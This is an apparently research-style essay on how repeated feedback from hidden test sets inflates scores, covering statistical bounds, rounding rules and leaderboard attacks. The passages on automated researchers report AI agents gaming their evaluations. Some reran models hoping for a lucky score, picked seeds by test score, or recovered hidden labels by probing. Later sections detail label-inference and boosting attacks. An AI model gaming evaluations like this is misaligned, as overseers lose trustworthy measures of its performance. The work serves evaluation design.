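# Limiting the feedback from a hidden test set so that its scores stay valid

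## Why repeated use makes a hidden test set unreliable

A holdout is a test set that is hidden from the people who build the systems under test and used only to score their submissions. Its scores estimate how well a model fitted on the rest of the data will do on new cases. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that this estimate is valid because the model is independent of the holdout, which makes the holdout a fresh sample for that model. But developers rarely use a holdout only once, and each further use can weaken the independence. Machine learning practitioners reused test sets even though statistics prescribed what *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls "locking test sets in a vault".

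The developer, who may be a person, a team or an AI agent, submits systems to the evaluator, who keeps the holdout and returns an answer to each submission. Each submission is called a query. A system's holdout score is its average score on the holdout items. Its true score is the average it would get over the whole population from which the evaluator drew those items. Everyone wants to know the true score, but nobody can observe it directly. The transcript is the full sequence of answers the evaluator has given. Leakage is any information about the particular holdout items that reaches later submissions.

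The evaluator has to choose a release rule and a query budget, preferably before the first submission. The release rule is the procedure for deciding what to report after each query: an exact score, a rounded score, a grade, pass or fail, or only a notice when a system beats the previous best. The query budget is a limit, fixed in advance, on the number of queries or on the number of answers of a given kind.

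Suppose an evaluator tests chat models for safety on a holdout of 2,000 prompts drawn at random from a much larger population. A model's score is its violation rate, the share of prompts on which it does something forbidden. A model with a true violation rate of 5% will fail on 100 of the 2,000 prompts on average, but it might fail on 93 in one draw and 108 in another. The standard error is the typical size of this chance difference between the holdout rate and the true rate, for a model chosen without using the holdout. Here it is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000), or 0.49 percentage points, which is about ten prompts.

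### Systems fixed in advance

For a single system, fixed before anyone consults the holdout, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far chance can push the score. If every item yields a score between 0 and 1, and the evaluator drew the n items independently, then

Pr( |holdout score − true score| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% with n = 2,000 gives ε = 3.0 points, compared with about one point for two standard errors in the example. The margin is wider because the inequality holds for any true violation rate. It does require that the system not depend on the test items in any way.

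Now let the developer fix k systems in advance and submit them all. The chance that at least one score strays by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2k·exp(−2nε²). This step is the union bound, and it needs no assumption about how the systems' errors relate to one another. Solving for ε at a failure probability δ gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

With δ still at 5%, the margin is 3.0 points for one system, 4.6 for a hundred, 5.7 for ten thousand and 6.6 for a million. The margin grows only as the square root of the logarithm of k, so by this calculation 2,000 prompts could serve a whole industry for years.

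### Picking the best of a hundred

Even when the margin of error is wide enough to cover every score, the best score can be misleading. Suppose a developer submits 100 variants of a model, all with a true violation rate of exactly 5% and with independent errors. Each holdout score has a standard error of 0.49 points. The lowest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, so the best variant looks about 2.51 × 0.49 ≈ 1.2 points better than it is. It has roughly 76 violations instead of the typical 100, a rate of 3.8%. If the company's threshold for release were 4%, this variant would pass, though it is no safer than the other 99.

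Each of the 100 scores was an unbiased estimate when the evaluator computed it, but the developer introduced bias by picking the lowest. The overfitting gap is the difference between holdout score and true score that comes from using earlier answers to choose the system. Ordinary sampling error can make a system look better or worse than it is, whereas this gap tends to make the chosen system look better.

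The example assumes independent errors, which makes it worse than most real cases. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, so their scores rise and fall together and differ less by luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect on real leaderboards while allowing for this correlation. They repeatedly resampled the tasks, reranked all the models, and measured how far the winner's score in each resample exceeded the same model's original score. Across 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was overstated by 0.9 points. Of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score in 2025, 7 were smaller than that. Keeping the tasks private would not have helped, because the bias comes from sampling noise, as Xu and colleagues note, and private benchmarks have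 that too.

Selection from a fixed list is easy to correct for because the evaluator knows how many systems were on it and can widen the margin or subtract the gain expected from luck. Correction is harder when the list was not written in advance.

### When answers shape the next submission

A query is adaptive when the developer chooses it based on earlier answers. Most development works this way. A team submits a model, looks at the violation rate, keeps the last change if the rate fell, and tries something else if it rose. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) models each system as a function of all earlier systems and answers. The answers depend on the items in the holdout, so from the second submission on, the system may depend on those items too. The holdout is then no longer a fresh sample for that system, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

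Applying the union bound to the systems the developer submitted does not repair the argument, because a different draw of 2,000 prompts would have produced different answers and led the developer to submit different systems. A list that is independent of the items has to contain every system the developer might have submitted after every possible run of answers. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues observe that the number of such possibilities can grow exponentially. They describe the huge implicit comparison that results as a "garden of forking paths", a phrase they borrow from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken.

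In a construction from Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), many classifiers answer a holdout of yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin for each one. An analyst submits them all, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each question. The combined classifier has learned nothing, so its true score is 50%. Its holdout score is higher because each classifier kept matches slightly more than half of the hidden answers on the holdout, and voting combines these small advantages. With 2,000 questions and 100 classifiers, the vote scores about 55% on the holdout, compared with just under 53% for the best single classifier. With 1,000 classifiers, the vote reaches about 65%, while the best single one is still below 54%.

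The developer in this construction needs only a total score for each submission and never learns the correct answer to any test question. Hardt and Recht show that the error grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), whereas for systems fixed in advance it grows no faster than √(log k / n). Dwork and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of sample size. When plain averages are used to answer fixed questions, the sample has to grow with the logarithm of the number of questions, but when the questions are adaptive, it has to grow in direct proportion to that number.

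A developer who tries 100 small edits to a model's safety instructions and merges every edit that lowered the violation rate is doing something much like picking the coin-tossers who scored well and polling them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes how trying to improve on a popular benchmark gradually selects techniques that suit that benchmark, much as repeated use of a validation set does, even when developers act in good faith. Still, heavily reused benchmarks have often stayed informative, as Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) note in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*.

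### How contamination differs

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in a system's training data. The system can then recall answers instead of working them out. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) pretrained dozens of language models on text that contained varying numbers of copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Scores rose with the number of copies, with a sharp increase at around 100 copies.

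Adaptive overfitting does not require such copies. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how AI agents exploit shortcuts in machine learning tasks, distinguishes the two problems by how information about the test set leaks. It can leak through the data, when related or nearly identical samples appear in both the training and test sets, or through the evaluator, when someone queries the same holdout repeatedly.

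Contamination and adaptive overfitting therefore need different remedies. An evaluator can reduce contamination by keeping the items secret and searching training data for copies. These measures do not prevent adaptive overfitting, which can occur even when every item is secret and the training data is clean. A strict release rule, in turn, does not help with a prompt that has already leaked into a training corpus.

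Some researchers conflate contamination with overfitting. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to improve small models' scores on safety benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy. They write that an agent "never sees benchmark test examples, so it cannot overfit a benchmark". Hiding the examples guards against contamination, but the agents could still overfit because they saw the scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' best result is biased upward because it is the maximum of roughly 150 noisy evaluations. They also made the check this problem calls for, testing the winning methods on a further benchmark that no agent had optimised for. The top method beat the untrained model there on all ten failures studied. The improvement was therefore real, but its size on the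 reused benchmarks is less trustworthy.

### Agents that submit by the hundred

Human teams work slowly, which used to limit how often they queried a hidden test set. In that project, five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared a leaderboard and a forum, so each could build on the feedback the others had received. Across all runs, the agents produced 1,601 methods. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples each. At a true violation rate of 5%, a test of that size has a standard error of 1.5 points, about three times that of the 2,000-prompt holdout, so chance can inflate the best of many scores much more.

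A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had run the same model again in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents unlimited submissions to a remote scoring service but withheld the correct labels. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out the labels of the five items they were least sure of by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose or fell. Capping submissions suppressed such behaviour only when the cap was around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

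A fast loop can adopt useless changes even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop for 200 rounds against a single holdout of 2,000 items. In each round, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies land by its forest cover. Under the simplest rule they tried, the loop adopted whichever change gained most on the holdout. Over 30 runs, 75 of the changes adopted under this rule, nearly one in five, brought no true improvement. Sun and colleagues attribute such mistakes to three causes: picking the best of several candidates within a round, testing over many rounds, and the dependence of later candidates on earlier results. Fresh data in every round would remove only the third cause.

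The final systems had nonetheless improved by 7.0 points on data the loop never touched, and the holdout overstated their improvement by just 0.43 points. The holdout therefore correctly showed that the systems had improved overall, but anyone using it to vet each change would have been wrong about one in five adopted changes. Where a change can introduce a safety fault, that error rate is more worrying than the small overstatement of the overall improvement.

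### The limits already in use

Evaluators limited feedback before they had a theory of it. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, restricted how often teams could resubmit and, to some extent, how many digits of the score they saw. It also kept part of the test set back for the final ranking. Participants still complained on its forums about overfitting to the holdout, because scores on the public leaderboard looked better than the final ones. When Blum and Hardt surveyed these practices in 2015, they called limits on precision and resubmission "poorly understood heuristics". An evaluator with 2,000 items had no principled way to choose between one decimal place and two, or between ten submissions and a thousand. Both limits reduce the number of different transcripts the evaluator could produce. The description-length argument of Dwork and colleagues, published the same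 year, relates this number to the error.

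## Counting the bits revealed and bounding the error

If the items of a holdout stay secret, everything a developer learns about them comes through the transcript. If only a few transcripts are possible, the developer could have arrived at only a few different final systems, and the evaluator can treat those systems as a list fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem based on the transcript's description length, which is the number of bits needed to single out one transcript among all that could have occurred. A pass-or-fail answer takes one bit, so a hundred of them take 100 bits.

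### From transcripts to a margin of error

Suppose the developer has received m answers and then submits one more system. The proof that this system's holdout score is still close to its true score has five steps.

1. Hold fixed everything that does not depend on the holdout: the training data, the random seeds, the developer's habits and hunches. What remains is a rule that turns answers into the next submission.
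2. Count the transcripts. If the first answer can take a₁ values, the second a₂ and so on, there are at most a₁ × a₂ × … × aₘ of them. Write this number as 2ᵇ, so that b is the description length in bits.
3. Attach one system to each transcript. Imagine handing the developer a sealed envelope of made-up answers, with no reference to the holdout, and noting which system comes out at the end. Doing this for every possible transcript gives a list of at most 2ᵇ systems, and the list does not depend on which items the evaluator drew.
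4. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each system on the list. Each one has a holdout score more than ε away from its true score with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²).
5. Add the probabilities. The real answers match the contents of one of the envelopes, so the real system is on the list, and the chance that its score strays by more than ε is at most 2ᵇ · 2·exp(−2nε²).

The made-up answers in the third step follow Bertran and colleagues' proof for their own release rule. They make Hoeffding's inequality usable again.

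For example, three pass-or-fail answers allow eight possible transcripts and therefore at most eight final systems. With 2,000 prompts, a single system fixed in advance has at most a 0.33% chance of a score more than four percentage points off. After three answers, the chance is at most eight times that, or 2.7%. Each further pass-or-fail answer doubles this bound.

Setting the probability in the last step equal to δ and solving for ε gives the working formula. With probability at least 1 − δ,

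|holdout score − true score| ≤ √( (b·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

This is the earlier formula for k systems fixed in advance, with 2ᵇ in place of k. Twenty pass-or-fail answers therefore widen the margin of error as much as testing about a million systems fixed in advance. To keep the margin at five points, the evaluator needs about 139 more prompts for each extra bit.

The formula holds whatever the developer's strategy, whether the developer is a careful team, a hundred agents pooling their results, or someone trying to beat the test by any calculation the answers allow. Dwork and colleagues state the theorem for any bad outcome, not only overfitting. If an outcome has probability at most β for every fixed transcript, it has probability at most 2ᵇβ for the transcript actually produced. The same factor applies to the probability of a false positive in a significance test, or of a ranking that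 puts the worse of two systems first.

The guarantee depends on how the evaluator behaves. The items must still be independent draws from the population, and the release rule and query budget must be fixed before the first submission. Bertran and colleagues point out that looking at the transcript first and then picking the budget that makes the bound look good invalidates the union bound. The count b must also include informal answers. If an engineer at the testing organisation tells the developer over lunch that the model did badly on the prompts about poisons, the developer has learned something that the count leaves out.

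The formula covers the final submission. Extending it to cover all the earlier ones as well adds at most one bit. The possible runs form a tree that branches at each answer, with a submission at every branching point and every tip. Because each branching point splits at least two ways, the tree has fewer branching points than tips, so the full list of systems is less than twice as long as the list of final ones.

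### A hundred answers from 2,000 prompts

The table applies the formula to the holdout of 2,000 prompts, with δ = 5%, for a system submitted after 100 earlier answers. In the fourth row, the evaluator stops answering after the fifth pass.

| What the evaluator reported 100 times | Possible transcripts | Bits | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 2,001¹⁰⁰ | 1,097 | 43.7 points |
| Score rounded to a whole percentage | 101¹⁰⁰ | 666 | 34.1 points |
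| Pass or fail | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 | 13.5 points |
| Pass or fail, with at most five passes | 79,375,496 | 26 | 7.4 points |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 3.0 points |

Rounding removes 95% of the values an answer can take, but it shrinks the margin by only about a fifth, from 44 points to 34. Both margins are too wide to be useful for a violation rate near 5%. The number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of values, so rounding reduces the answer only from 11 bits to 6.7. The margin shrinks even less because it grows with the square root of the number of bits.

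A pass-or-fail answer reveals less, only one bit, but the bits still add up with every query. The fourth row differs because at most five of its 100 answers can be passes, so the positions of the passes describe the whole transcript. Its 26 bits are the logarithm of the number of ways to place up to five passes among 100 answers.

The cap's advantage is clearer with more queries. After 1,000 pass-or-fail answers with no cap on passes, the transcript has 1,000 bits and the margin is 42 points. With a cap of five passes, the transcript has 43 bits and the margin is 9.1 points, less than two points more than after 100 queries. Dwork and colleagues built their SparseValidate procedure on this way of counting bits, and the Ladder of Blum and Hardt, which reports only improvements on the best score, also relies on it.

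All these margins are upper bounds, and a developer's actual overfitting may be much smaller. Hardt and Recht describe a vote of coin-tossing classifiers that gained about five points from 100 exact scores on 2,000 questions, where the margin in the table is 44 points. Finding little overfitting after heavy reuse of a holdout is therefore consistent with the theorem. But once an evaluator has given out 100 exact scores, the bound is too loose to show that the next score is valid.

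### A smaller margin for low violation rates

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that item scores vary as much as possible. For items that a model either passes or fails, variance is largest when the true rate is 50%. Safety metrics are usually close to zero, where scores vary much less by chance, so a bound that accounts for the lower variance can give the evaluator a smaller margin of error from the same number of transcripts.

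The replacement uses the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two rates p and q are:

KL(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If a system fixed in advance has true rate μ, the chance that its holdout rate comes out at t or beyond, on either chosen side of μ, is at most exp(−n·KL(t‖μ)). Hoeffding's bound follows from this one by replacing the divergence with 2(t − μ)², which is never larger and is nearly equal only around one half. The union over 2ᵇ transcripts goes through as before. After observing a holdout rate p, the evaluator keeps every true rate μ for which

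n·KL(p‖μ) ≤ b·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)

These rates form an interval around p, and a computer finds the two ends by trial and error in a few steps.

If the next model in the row with at most five passes violates on exactly 100 of the 2,000 prompts, a rate of 5%, Hoeffding's margin of 7.4 points puts the true rate between zero and 12.4%. The binomial interval is 2.4% to 8.9%. If release required a true rate below 10%, the model would meet the rule under the binomial calculation but not under Hoeffding's. With no earlier answers, the binomial interval would have been 3.8% to 6.4%, so the 26 bits still widen it.

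The interval extends further above the observed rate than below it because higher rates come with more chance variation. The margin is multiplied by roughly √(4p(1 − p)), which is 0.44 at a rate of 5%. Bertran and colleagues saw a similar gain for an image classifier with about 94% accuracy on 5,000 validation images, where the margin fell from 4.7 points either way to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. The tighter version doesn't require changing anything fixed in advance, so an evaluator whose items are scored yes or no has no reason to prefer the looser one.

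### Max-information

Counting transcripts works well when every answer comes from a short list. Some evaluators may also want to give answers of another kind, such as scores with random noise added to satisfy differential privacy, and the number of possible values is then a poor guide to what an answer gives away. Dwork and colleagues introduced a measure called max-information that covers both. The max-information between a holdout S and a transcript Y is the smallest k such that, for every possible holdout s and every possible transcript y,

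Pr(S = s | Y = y) ≤ 2ᵏ · Pr(S = s)

Seeing the transcript makes any particular holdout at most 2ᵏ times as likely as it was before. So if an error would have probability p when the system is independent of the holdout, it has probability at most 2ᵏp when the system depends on the holdout through the transcript.

This strict form of the measure is often too severe. Suppose a pass-or-fail answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being a pass, over the random draw of the holdout, and it comes out as a pass. That result rules out all but a millionth of the possible holdouts by probability and makes each of the rest a million times as likely, so the max-information is about 20 bits even though the answer has only two possible values. The approximate version therefore allows a small extra failure probability β, and the bound becomes 2ᵏp + β. A transcript with N possible values then has max-information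 of at most log₂(N/β), because the transcripts less likely than β/N have a total probability of at most β.

Counting directly gives a failure probability of at most Np, whereas going through max-information gives the looser bound 2√(Np). For 100 pass-or-fail answers and the same 2,000 prompts, this widens the margin from 13.5 points to 13.9.

In return, the evaluator gets a bound that can be added up across answers. If the first answer has approximate max-information of at most k₁ with allowance β₁, and the second has at most k₂ with allowance β₂ whatever the first one was, the two together have at most k₁ + k₂ with allowance β₁ + β₂. This holds even if the developer chooses the second query after seeing the first answer. However, each bound has to hold for every distribution the holdout could have, because once an answer is known, the items no longer look like independent draws from the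 population. Short answers and answers with the strictest form of differential privacy both meet this condition, so an evaluator can mix the two kinds in any order, as Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) note in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*.

Rogers and colleagues also show how to use the total in a significance test. If the choice of test depended on answers with max-information k, the analyst subtracts β from the significance level and divides the result by 2ᵏ. Suppose a developer has received answers with a max-information of five bits and wants to show that the new model violates less often than the old one. To keep the risk of a false claim at 5%, the developer needs a result that is significant at about 0.16%.

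### Predictable answers

Counting transcripts assigns one full bit to a pass-or-fail answer even when everybody knew what it would be. Suppose the threshold is a violation rate of 5% and the developer submits a model whose true rate is 1%. The model would pass on practically any set of 2,000 prompts from the population. The developer may learn something about the model from the answer, but almost nothing about which prompts are in this holdout. Only information about the holdout's specific prompts can produce an overfitting gap. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, call it "bad information usage", as opposed to the true signal an analyst is looking for.

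In information theory, an answer that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, and the average over all possible answers is the entropy. Here p is the probability over random draws of the holdout. If an answer is a fail on 95% of draws, a fail carries 0.07 bits and a pass carries 4.3, for an average of 0.29 bits instead of one. Similarly, if a first submission has a true violation rate of 5%, its exact score has 2,001 possible values and so a nominal 11 bits, but nearly all draws would give between 70 and 130 violations, so the entropy is only about 5.3 bits. Rounded to a whole percentage, the score carries about 1.2 bits instead of the nominal 6.7. Rounding removes more information in typical use than the table suggests.

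Mutual information, written I, measures how much the submitted system reveals about the holdout on average. It can never exceed the entropy of the transcript, which in turn can never exceed b. For scores between 0 and 1, Russo and Zou's bound becomes

expected overfitting gap ≤ √( I / 2n )

with I in nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result to infinite collections of possible systems. Both papers show that the information in a sequence of adaptive answers is a sum, with each answer adding only what the earlier ones had not already revealed. An answer about a near-copy of a model tested yesterday adds little.

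The best-of-a-hundred example from the previous section can be used to check the formula. When 100 variants are equally good, each is equally likely to score highest, so the choice reveals ln 100 = 4.6 nats. The bound on the bias is then √(2 × 4.6), or about 3.0 standard errors, compared with a true average of 2.5. If one variant is much better than the rest, as when a developer compares a good idea with a bad one, it wins on nearly every draw of the holdout, so the choice reveals almost nothing and the bias nearly vanishes. Russo and Zou simulated this with 1,000 noisy estimates, of which one had a real effect. As they raised that effect from one to four standard deviations, the entropy of the choice and the bias of the winning estimate both fell.

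If 100 pass-or-fail answers are each as uncertain as a coin toss, they reveal 100 bits in total, and the expected gap after them is at most 13.2 points. If each answer instead has a 95% chance of being a fail, regardless of the earlier answers, the total falls to 29 bits and the bound to 7.0 points. That is close to what the cap of five passes achieved in the table, even though the evaluator imposed no cap here.

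Even the mutual information, I, can overstate the risk of bias. In another of Russo and Zou's examples, an analyst measures many biological markers, picks the one whose measurements vary most, and reports its average. The choice depends heavily on the data, but when the data are normally distributed, the sample variance is independent of the sample average, so the reported average is unbiased.

### Average gaps and rare failures

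The bound on the expected gap applies to an average over all the holdouts the evaluator might have drawn, so the gap can occasionally be large even when the bound is small. For example, a holdout might have 2,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses. The evaluator publishes nothing 99% of the time and the complete answer key the other 1%. The mutual information is 1% of 2,000 bits, or 20 bits, and the formula gives a bound on the expected gap of just under six points. The bound holds, since the actual average is half a point. But in the 1% of cases where the key is published, a developer can submit a system that scores 100% on the holdout when its true accuracy is 50%.

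An evaluator who must approve or reject one particular model on one particular holdout needs protection against that hundredth case. Dwork and colleagues show that, with k bits of mutual information, an error that would have probability p under independence can reach a probability of k/(2·log₂(1/p)). If p is one in a million, a single bit of mutual information allows the probability to rise to 2.5%, while a single bit of max-information allows it to rise only to two in a million.

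Xu and Raginsky also prove a bound on the probability of a large gap, but it divides the mutual information by the failure probability. If an evaluator knows only that the mutual information is at most 26 bits and wants the 7.4-point margin with 95% confidence, their theorem requires about 134,000 prompts, compared with 2,000 when counting transcripts. A sharper inequality from Bassily and colleagues reduces this to about 35,000, but it depends on the failure probability in the same way. Reducing the risk from 5% to 0.1% therefore increases the requirement about fiftyfold under either bound, while an evaluator who has counted transcripts needs only about 360 more prompts.

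In safety tests, the evaluator's reason for believing that informative answers are rare therefore matters. Expecting most submissions to fail limits the average gap, whereas capping the number of passes limits the number of possible transcripts and so the chance of a large gap in a particular test.

Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, use a measure that gives this stronger kind of guarantee and also accounts for randomness in the answers. The maximal leakage, L, is the logarithm of a sum over all possible transcripts, where each transcript contributes the highest probability that any holdout gives it. L replaces b·ln 2 in the working formula, with no need for the allowance β, and it too adds up over successive answers. When the release rule involves no randomness, each transcript contributes 1 to the sum, so L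 is the logarithm of the number of transcripts. If the evaluator flips each pass-or-fail answer with probability one quarter, an answer leaks 0.58 bits instead of one, and the margin after 100 answers falls from 13.5 points to 10.5. For the evaluator who publishes the answer key one time in a hundred, the maximal leakage is 1,993 bits, compared with 20 bits of mutual information.

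## Rounding scores and reporting grades

The simplest way to reveal less about a holdout is to round its scores. The evaluator has to choose a step h, the distance between neighbouring reported values. Three calculations show how much precision is lost with a given step and how much less the rounded scores reveal about the holdout.

1. Compute the standard error s of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/n), at a rate p near the values that matter for the decision. For 2,000 prompts and a violation rate of 5%, it is 0.49 points.
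2. Compare h with s. Rounding moves a score by up to h/2 in either direction. If h is no more than about twice s, these shifts spread almost evenly over that range, and an evenly spread error of width h has variance h²/12. The reported score then has variance s² + h²/12. At h = s, the variance rises by a twelfth and the standard error by 4%.
3. Count the remaining values, about 1/h + 1, and take the logarithm to base 2. This is the number of bits each answer adds to the description length.

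| Step | Values left | Bits per answer | Rise in standard error | Two holdout rates that look equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact score) | 2,001 | 11.0 | None | None |
| 0.5 points | 201 | 7.7 | 4% | 4.8% and 5.2% |
| 1 point | 101 | 6.7 | 16% | 4.6% and 5.4% |
| 5 points | 21 | 4.4 | Varies | 2.6% and 7.4% |

Rounding scores to steps of one standard error loses almost no useful precision, but it also does little to limit feedback. For scores near 50%, the standard error is 1.1 points. Steps of that size leave about 90 possible values and cut an answer from 11 bits to 6.5. The number of exact values grows with the holdout size n and the number of rounded values with √n, so this kind of rounding removes a little less than half the bits even for a larger holdout. Blum and Hardt also note that, up to a constant factor, an answer accurate to 1/n reveals as many bits as one accurate to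 1/√n.

Rounding can also hide differences between models. If two holdout scores differ by d, and d is smaller than the rounding step h, the chance that they round to the same value is usually about 1 − d/h. Otherwise they appear a full step apart. With a step of one percentage point, a difference of eight prompts in 2,000 disappears 60% of the time and looks like a difference of 20 prompts the other 40%.

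A difference small enough to be noise between two unrelated models can be solid evidence between two versions of the same model. Suppose a patch changes the verdict on only 20 of 2,000 prompts, fixing 15 and breaking 5. The violation rate falls by half a point, about one standard error of a single score. But the other 1,980 verdicts are identical and add no noise to the comparison. If the patch were useless, 15 or more of the 20 changes would be improvements only 2% of the time. Rounding to whole points would hide this gain in half of all cases. An evaluator who rounds can still compare the two versions prompt by prompt in private and report only which did better, revealing one bit of information.

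### The boosting attack

Rounding scores in steps of about one standard error does not stop a developer who sets out to exploit them. Such a developer can use the vote of coin-tossing classifiers described earlier, which Blum and Hardt call the boosting attack. Against a holdout of n yes-or-no labels, the attacker submits k lists of random labels, then a final list made by majority vote of those that scored 50% or better.

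Blum and Hardt prove that, with probability two thirds, the final list beats 50% on the holdout by an amount of order √(k/n). The proof requires only that each answer lie within 1/√n of the exact score, which is two standard errors for random labels. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places at the time, which is precise enough for any test set of up to ten billion items.

They also ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000. One version of the leaderboard rounded scores to the nearest 0.00001, and the other to the nearest 1/√4,000, or about 0.0158. In both versions, averaged over five repetitions, the standard leaderboard showed the attacker's final list as much better than chance, although the list's error stayed close to 50% on the 8,000 labels the leaderboard had not used. Their own Ladder procedure resisted a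 version of the attack adapted to it.

The coarser rounding, in steps of 0.0158, fails because the rounded score still shows which side of the average most random lists fell on. Random lists cluster around an error of 50%, and the nearest boundary between two reported values is at 49.8%, a quarter of a standard error away.

### How large the gap becomes

The attack improves if the attacker also uses the lists that scored below 50%, because reversing every label in a list that scored 49% produces one that scores 51%. Applying the normal approximation twice then gives the size of the gap.

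Start with a single list. Its number of correct labels has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. After the reversals, every list is at or above the mean, by √(2/π) standard deviations on average. Dividing by n, a typical list matches the hidden labels on a share ½ + γ of the items, where

γ = 1/√(2πn)

For 4,000 labels, γ is 0.63 points. Now consider a single item. It receives k nearly independent votes, each correct with probability ½ + γ. The number of correct votes exceeds k/2 by kγ on average, with a standard deviation of about √k/2. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the majority is correct with probability

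Φ(2γ√k) ≈ ½ + (1/π)·√(k/n)

With 400 submissions and a holdout of 4,000 labeled items, a coin-flip predictor looks 60% accurate, ten points above its true accuracy. With a holdout of 2,000 items, it would look 64% accurate.

This attack uses only one bit of each answer, namely whether the score was above or below one half, so it can show how tight the description-length bound is for one-bit answers. Setting b = k in the working formula and leaving out the small term for the failure probability gives an upper limit of √(k·ln 2 / 2n), or 0.59√(k/n). The attack reaches 0.32√(k/n), more than half of that, so the limit is within a factor of two of the best possible general bound for one-bit answers.

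The remaining digits of the score help this kind of attacker only a little. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, weight each list's vote by its score, so that a list at 52% counts for more than one at 50.1%. Repeating the calculation above with these weights gives a gap of about 0.40√(k/n), a quarter more than from one bit. The upper bound for exact scores on 2,000 items is more than three times the bound for one-bit answers, so an attacker who only combines votes item by item cannot achieve most of the increase it allows.

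### Steps much wider than the standard error

When the rounding step h is ten times the standard error s, most answers reveal nothing about the items, because a model whose true score lies in the middle of a band gets the same reported value on practically every draw of the holdout. An answer carries about 2.6·s/h bits on average over all positions within a band. For the five-point step and a violation rate near 5%, that is 0.25 bits instead of the nominal 4.4. Rounding also stalls the boosting attack, because on 4,000 labels about 998 of every 1,000 random lists would be reported as 50%.

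Near a rounding boundary, though, a reported score can still reveal up to one bit, and an attacker who can edit individual predictions can find a boundary quickly. The attacker starts with two lists of predictions that received different reported scores. Changing the first list into the second one item at a time must change the reported score at some point, and binary search finds that point in at most 11 submissions for 2,000 items. There, one more correct prediction is enough to change the reported score, so the attacker can change any other prediction and learn whether it had been wrong. With yes-or-no labels, this recovers one label per submission, however coarse the rounding. The agents studied by Wen and colleagues probed items in the same way using unrounded scores, and rounding would have added about a dozen submissions.

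Developers can also end up near a boundary without meaning to. A team that keeps working until its model reaches the next grade will often submit when the model is close to that boundary. The average of 0.25 bits therefore describes casual use fairly well, but an evaluator who wants a guarantee has to allow for the nominal 4.4 bits.

### Recovering labels from precise scores

Some metrics leak information about the hidden answers much faster than accuracy does. Log-loss, a common metric for systems that output probabilities, is the average of −ln q over all items, where q is the probability the system gave to the correct answer. The submitter can choose these probabilities so that each item's correct answer changes the total by its own identifiable amount.

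Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, use prime numbers to recover hidden labels from a reported loss. For five yes-or-no items, the attacker assigns the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 and submits p/(p + 1) as the probability of "yes" for the item with prime p, which gives 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. A short calculation turns the reported loss into the product of the primes whose items have the label "yes". If the product is 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11, the second, third and fifth labels are "yes" and the others are "no". With unlimited precision, one score would reveal every label in a test set of any size. With ordinary computer arithmetic, Aggarwal and colleagues recovered all 25,000 labels of a film-review test set, using one query for every five labels.

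Rounding the loss only slows this attack, because rounding adds an error of known maximum size. The attacker moves the probabilities closer to 0 and 1 until any two possible labellings of the probed items produce losses that can be told apart despite the error. In simulations, Aggarwal and colleagues still recovered every label when the added error was about as large as the loss.

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used an attack of this kind in a real Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening, which had 512 test images in three classes. Most submissions probed six images at a time and gave equal probabilities to all three classes for the other unsolved images. Six images have 729 possible labellings, and Whitehill could identify the right one from the reported loss. After 98 submissions, at up to five a day, Whitehill had a perfect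 loss of 0.00000 and ranked fourth of 848 contestants without having trained a classifier. The entry fell to 225th when the final ranking included images that the earlier scores had not covered.

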